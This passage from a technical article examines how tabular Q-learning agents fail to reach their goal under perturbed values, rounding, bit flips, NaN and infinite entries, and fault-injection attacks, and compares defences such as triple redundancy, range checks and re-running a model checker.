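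If the agent only has to reach the goal eventually, the softmax agent can't fail in the corridor. As long as the values stay finite, changing them never adds or removes a transition in the Markov chain that Gross and Spieker would build, so the almost-sure verdict is the same for every table. For the same reason, no table makes a softmax agent perfectly safe in an environment with holes it can step into. Lowering the temperature reduces the risk but makes the policy more sensitive to changes in the values, because the same e then changes the odds by a larger factor.

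### Changes to the environment

The environment can also differ from its model while the values stay intact. In *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021) fix the policy and let an attacker change each transition probability by up to ε, as long as the probabilities from each state still sum to 1. They distinguish attackers who can only alter the probabilities of existing transitions from those who can also add new ones.

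The effect is usually gradual. If the corridor had a hole that an attacker could make reachable from every position, then with ε = 0.1 the agent would survive each of its three steps with probability 0.9. Its chance of success would fall from 1 to 0.729. Losses can still add up quickly on longer routes. Oakley and colleagues measured the probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps on a 5 × 5 grid. An attacker who controlled a fifth of the states and could add transitions reduced it from over 95% to nearly 0 at ε = 0.3. An attacker who controlled 12% of the states and could only alter existing transitions left it at 85% or higher, although part of this difference is due to the smaller number of states.

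Oakley and colleagues mention that an attacker could also change the policy itself, but they leave this case aside because it is a discrete switch from one action to another. The reachability radius covers this case, which is easier to solve exactly because it is discrete. To find the worst change in the probabilities, Oakley and colleagues use a local numerical optimiser. The problem is generally not convex, so there may be a worse attack than the one the optimiser finds. For plain reachability, Suilen and colleagues describe a version of value iteration that assumes the worst permitted probabilities at each step and so avoids this weakness.

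### Errors in what the agent observes

An agent with a correct table can also look up the wrong row because its sensors misread the state. Most work on this problem concerns neural networks with continuous inputs. *CROP* (2021) defines a certified radius for a single decision as the largest disturbance of the input that leaves the action unchanged. It also defines a lower bound on the total reward when disturbances occur at every step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends such bounds to performance measures that account for risk.

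To get from values to distances in the input, these methods add random noise to the input and average the Q-values over it. In *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), the best action stays the best if the disturbance is no larger than

(σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, q₁ and q₂ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For averaged values of 0.81 and 0.729, the permitted disturbance is 0.134σ. The action gap determines how far the input can move, as it does for the values in a table.

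For a table, the designer can adapt the exact test instead. In each state, they keep the greedy actions from all the table rows the agent might read there, then compute the minimum probability as before. A policy can fail this test even when its values have a comfortable margin. Suppose the agent breaks ties in the 3 × 3 grid by moving right, so it walks along the top row and then down to the goal in the bottom right corner. If it reaches the top right corner but reads the table row for the cell to the left, it tries to move right and hits the wall. If it keeps making this mistake, it never reaches the goal, even though every value in its table is exact.

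## What happens when stored values are rounded or corrupted

Small devices often store Q-values as fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits after the point. With 8 of these fractional bits, neighbouring stored values are 1/256 apart, so rounding changes an entry by at most 1/512, or about 0.002. By the formula from the previous section, the exact table is guaranteed to tolerate this error as long as γ^(d−1) × (1 − γ) is larger than 1/256. At γ = 0.9, this holds up to 31 steps from the goal.

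The agent may still reach the goal at that distance. The reachability radius allows for errors that lower the best value and raise another, whereas rounding a finished table can make two values equal but can't reverse their order. Suppose the agent starts at the wall of a longer corridor. If the wall is 32 steps from the goal, the entries there for right and left round to 10/256 and 9/256, and the agent still moves right. At 36 steps, both round to 6/256, and if the agent breaks ties by moving left, it walks into the wall forever. Every corridor of 42 steps or more has a tie that can stop the agent, and at 61 or more steps from the goal, all the entries round to 0.

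### Rounding during training

Rounding after every update does more damage, because it can cancel small updates. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the device rounds each new entry to 8 fractional bits. Once an entry is within about 0.02 of its target, the update would move it by less than 1/512, so it rounds back to its old value. The entry next to the goal therefore stops at 252/256 instead of reaching 1. This makes the target for the entry one step further back too low, and that entry also stops short of its target. If the table starts at zero, the entries 19 steps from the goal stay at 0 however long the agent trains.

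In published hardware tests, rounding has had little effect on the policy. Da Silva, Torquato and Fernandes (2019), in *Parallel Implementation of Reinforcement Learning Q-Learning Technique for FPGA*, ran Q-learning on a chip with reconfigurable circuits. A simulated robot had to reach a target room among six, with a reward of 100 for entering it and −500 for hitting an outer wall. With 14, 10, 6 and 2 fractional bits, the errors in the values were 0.01%, 0.17%, 2.61% and 33.2% respectively, but the policy was the same each time.

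The 33.2% error probably comes more from rounding the discount factor than from rounding the table. If the chip also stored the discount factor with 2 fractional bits, it would have rounded 0.8 to 0.75, and recomputing the values with 0.75 gives nearly the numbers that Da Silva and colleagues report. Every entry fell by between 47 and 53, which is more than the exact table's radius of 40, but the order of the actions stayed the same because all the entries fell by similar amounts.

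The task was also easy, because no room is more than three moves from the goal and the smallest gap between unequal action values is 80, which is 320 times the spacing of the stored numbers. *Reinforcement Learning for Hardware Acceleration and System-Level Optimization* (Kheddar, 2026) describes another design in which going from 32 to 16 bits preserved the optimal policy. Results like these don't carry over to long routes, where the gaps between action values are much narrower.

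### One flipped bit

Radiation, a voltage disturbance or a manufacturing defect can change a single bit in memory. The effect depends on which bit changes. In a 16-bit format with one sign bit, seven integer bits and eight fractional bits, flipping the lowest bit changes an entry by about 0.004, flipping the highest integer bit changes it by 64, and flipping the sign bit changes it by 128 in the usual encoding of negative numbers.

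The corridor's optimal table takes up 96 bits in this format, and 31 of the 96 possible single-bit flips stop the agent from reaching the goal from s0. Of these, 21 are in the integer bits of the entries for left, where a flip gives a bad action a high value. No value in this table exceeds 1, so a single integer bit would be enough, and removing the other six would eliminate 18 of the 31 harmful flips.

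Floating-point numbers have a much larger range because some of their bits store an exponent. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.729 into about 2.5 × 10³⁸ and 1 into infinity.

One wrong entry can create a loop, as in the altered corridor table. In a deterministic environment, the agent loops whenever the rest of the policy leads it back to the faulty state. This always happens in the corridor, because a wrong move leaves the agent at the wall or to the left of the faulty state, and the only way to the goal passes through that state.

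An agent that is still learning can correct a finite error, but correcting an inflated value can take many updates. If a flip raises the entry for left in s0 to 64.73, the agent hits the wall and updates the entry using that same high value as its estimate of future reward. Each bump therefore multiplies the entry by 1 − α × (1 − γ), which is 0.93 when the learning rate α is 0.7 and γ = 0.9. The agent needs 61 bumps before it prefers to move right, or over 1,200 if the entry starts at 2.5 × 10³⁸.

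Some designs prevent even this slow recovery. The design in *Resource-efficient and low-power implementation of the Q-learning algorithm on FPGA* (Bazmalah, 2026) saves power by writing a new value to memory only if it is larger than the old one. Bazmalah reports that the design converges to the optimal policy in a grid world. But if a fault raises an entry too far, no later update can lower it.

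### Infinite values and NaN

Floating-point formats also include NaN ("not a number"), the result of undefined calculations such as infinity minus infinity. Ordinary updates rarely repair an infinite value or a NaN. If the program computes the new entry as (1 − α) × old value + α × target, with α below 1, an infinite entry stays infinite. If it uses the equivalent form from the first section, old value + α × (target − old value), a finite target turns positive infinity into NaN. Arithmetic with a NaN gives another NaN.

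Positive infinity also spreads backwards from state to state, as the goal's value does during training. If a fault makes the entry for right in s0 infinite, the greedy policy doesn't change, because right was already the best action there, and it still reaches the goal from every start. But if the agent then explores by moving left in s1, the entry for that move becomes infinite too, because the highest value in s0 is infinite. From then on, the agent turns back in s1 and alternates between s0 and s1. If it later explores left in s2, which is one step from the goal, it will turn back there as well.

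The effect of a NaN depends on the code. A program usually scans a row and switches to another action only if its value is greater than the best so far. Every comparison with NaN is false, so the program never switches to an action whose value is NaN. If the first action's value is NaN, however, the program never switches away from it, and the NaN also enters the updates of any state that leads to that row's state. If left is the first action in the corridor, a NaN in either entry of s0 traps the agent, but only a NaN for left spreads to other entries.

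### Faults in a navigation table

Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, compared 8-bit Q-tables with neural networks on grids with obstacles. They flipped random bits, varying the share of bits affected (the bit error rate), and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. They measured the success rate as the share of trials in which the agent reached the goal. The paper shows most success rates as shades of colour, so its trends are easier to read than its exact figures.

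Transient faults, which flipped bits in a single training episode, did little harm if they were rare and came early. Above a certain error rate, or late in training, they quickly reduced the success rate. A few runs with faults produced better policies than runs without them, which Wan and colleagues attribute to extra exploration. After faults in the 900th episode, both the tables and the networks eventually recovered, but the tables needed about twice as many episodes.

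Permanent faults, which hold a bit at 0 or 1, did less damage than transient faults late in training because the agent could learn to avoid the affected cells. Holding bits at 1 was slightly worse than holding them at 0 for the tables, whose trained values contained about three times as many 0s as 1s. The networks were much more sensitive than the tables to bits stuck at 1, which clearly disrupted their training at an error rate of 0.2%, while bits stuck at 0 had a negligible effect up to 0.7%.

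In trained agents, a fault that affected one reading of the stored values had a negligible effect on success compared with a fault in the memory itself. This fits the earlier argument about loops. An agent can usually still reach the goal after one wrong move, but a corrupted entry sends it the wrong way every time it visits that state.

Wan and colleagues also tested a defence that increases exploration when the agent's reward suddenly drops during training. It made almost all transient faults in the first 800 episodes harmless and reduced the effect of permanent faults by 10%. The defence doesn't help a deployed agent with a frozen table, because exploring doesn't change the table.

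### Deliberate faults on a microcontroller

In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) ran Q-learning on a microcontroller and briefly disturbed its power supply or clock, as an attacker with physical access to the device could. On the 4 × 4 Frozen Lake map, some faults during learning changed the reward that the program read, for instance to about 2.1 or NaN. Others wrote values that were too high, too low, infinite or NaN into the table. A wrong reward directly affects only one update, but the result of that update stays in the table.

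Faults during action selection made a trained agent take the wrong action without changing any stored value. Some faults forced the same action in several states, most often "up", and others produced action numbers that don't exist. Robust Q-learning, a variant that plans for unfavourable changes in the environment, didn't protect against either kind of fault.

To measure recovery, Slooff and colleagues inserted faulty values into an agent that stores one weight for every state-action pair, which makes it almost the same as a table. Of 91 finite values, 68 left the policy optimal. The agent recovered from the other 23 in a median of 3 episodes and a maximum of 469. Of 39 infinite or NaN values, 30 changed the policy, and the agent didn't recover from 28 of these within 600 episodes. An ordinary table might do somewhat better because it keeps states separate. This agent multiplies unused weights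 by zero, and zero times infinity is NaN, so a single infinite weight can affect other states.

Another test used a traffic light controller for one simulated junction, with a table of 256 states and two actions. The controller kept learning while it operated. A single infinite value raised the accumulated waiting time 148-fold, from about 133 to 19,500 seconds, and the average queue grew from about 7 to 35 vehicles. The controller did not recover within 100 episodes, and three repeats gave consistent results.

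About 20 of the table's 512 entries (under 4%) became infinite or NaN. They did so much damage because they belonged to the states that the controller kept returning to once traffic had jammed, so the share of corrupted entries is a poor measure of risk.

Neither study reports a formal check of reachability. Wan and colleagues counted successful trials, while Slooff and colleagues compared faulty tables and policies with fault-free versions and measured traffic performance. Their results cover the tested cases but don't prove that an agent reaches its goal under every fault of a given size.

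### Redundancy and range checks

One defence is to store three copies of the table and use the majority value for each entry. Slooff and colleagues added a repair step that compares the three copies of an entry after each update and overwrites any copy that differs from the other two. In 200 attempts to corrupt the traffic controller's update, 72 caused a fault in the table, and the repair step corrected all of them. The other 128 halted the device, which also stops the agent from reaching its goal, although an operator can at least notice the halt.

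Keeping three copies doesn't protect against a wrong finite reward, because the program reads the reward once and uses it to update every copy, which produces three identical errors. The voting code is also a single point of failure, and voltage faults could still change the chosen action on Frozen Lake, though less consistently. Slooff and colleagues did not test an attacker who corrupts several copies in the same update.

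A range check rejects values that a correct table can't contain. Wan and colleagues used one on neural networks, taking the permitted range from the trained weights and adding a 10% margin. It doubled the success rate on the grid and added less than 3% to the runtime. Slooff and colleagues suggest rejecting infinite and NaN values before storing them, but did not test this.

In the corridor, every correct value lies between 0 and 1. A check for this range would catch 24 of the 31 harmful flips counted earlier, but it would miss the other seven, such as a flip that raises the entry for left in s0 from 0.73 to 0.98. Whether the check catches NaN depends on how it is written. "Accept if the value is at least 0 and at most 1" rejects NaN, but "reject if the value is below 0 or above 1" accepts it because both comparisons are false.

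Detecting a bad value doesn't restore the correct one. Wan and colleagues skip operations that involve an abnormal weight, which works because most weights in their networks are close to zero. In the corridor, replacing a bad entry with zero would fix the policy if the entry was for left, but if it was for right, an agent starting in s0 would still never reach the goal. Restoring the correct value in a table requires a backup copy.

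### Re-running the model checker

A designer can also read the table back from the device, rebuild the transition system and check it again. This catches all seven flips that the range check misses, and it passes tables whose errors don't matter. The checking script must handle NaN exactly as the device does. For example, Python's `numpy.argmax` picks the first NaN in a table row, while the program described above picks a NaN only if it belongs to the first action.

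The model checker verifies only a frozen table, so it can miss a fault that spreads later. For example, the corridor table passes if the entry for right in s0 is infinite, but one exploratory step can then make the agent fail. A learning agent therefore needs a check for infinite and NaN values as well as the model checker.

| Fault | Three copies with voting | Range check | Model checker on the stored table |
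|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful value within the normal range, in one copy | corrects it | misses it | detects it |
| Infinite value or NaN, in one copy | corrects it | detects it | detects it if the current policy fails |
| Wrong finite reward during learning | misses it | detects it if the stored result is out of range | detects it if the current policy fails |
| Wrong action chosen from a correct table | can miss it | misses it | misses it |

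No check of the table can detect a fault in action selection, because the table is still correct. But the designer can use the model checker before deployment to find out whether the agent would still reach the goal after such a fault. The model needs one extra variable that records whether a fault has happened. While no fault has happened, the agent may take either its greedy action or any other action. Taking another action counts as the fault, and from then on the agent always follows the table. If AF goal holds in this model, a single wrong action can't keep the agent from the goal.

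The corridor with its optimal table passes this test, since the agent reaches the goal from every position. Frozen Lake's standard 4 × 4 map fails it even with slipping turned off, because the first step of every route ends beside a hole. If faults can recur without limit, the corridor fails too, because the agent may move left at every step.
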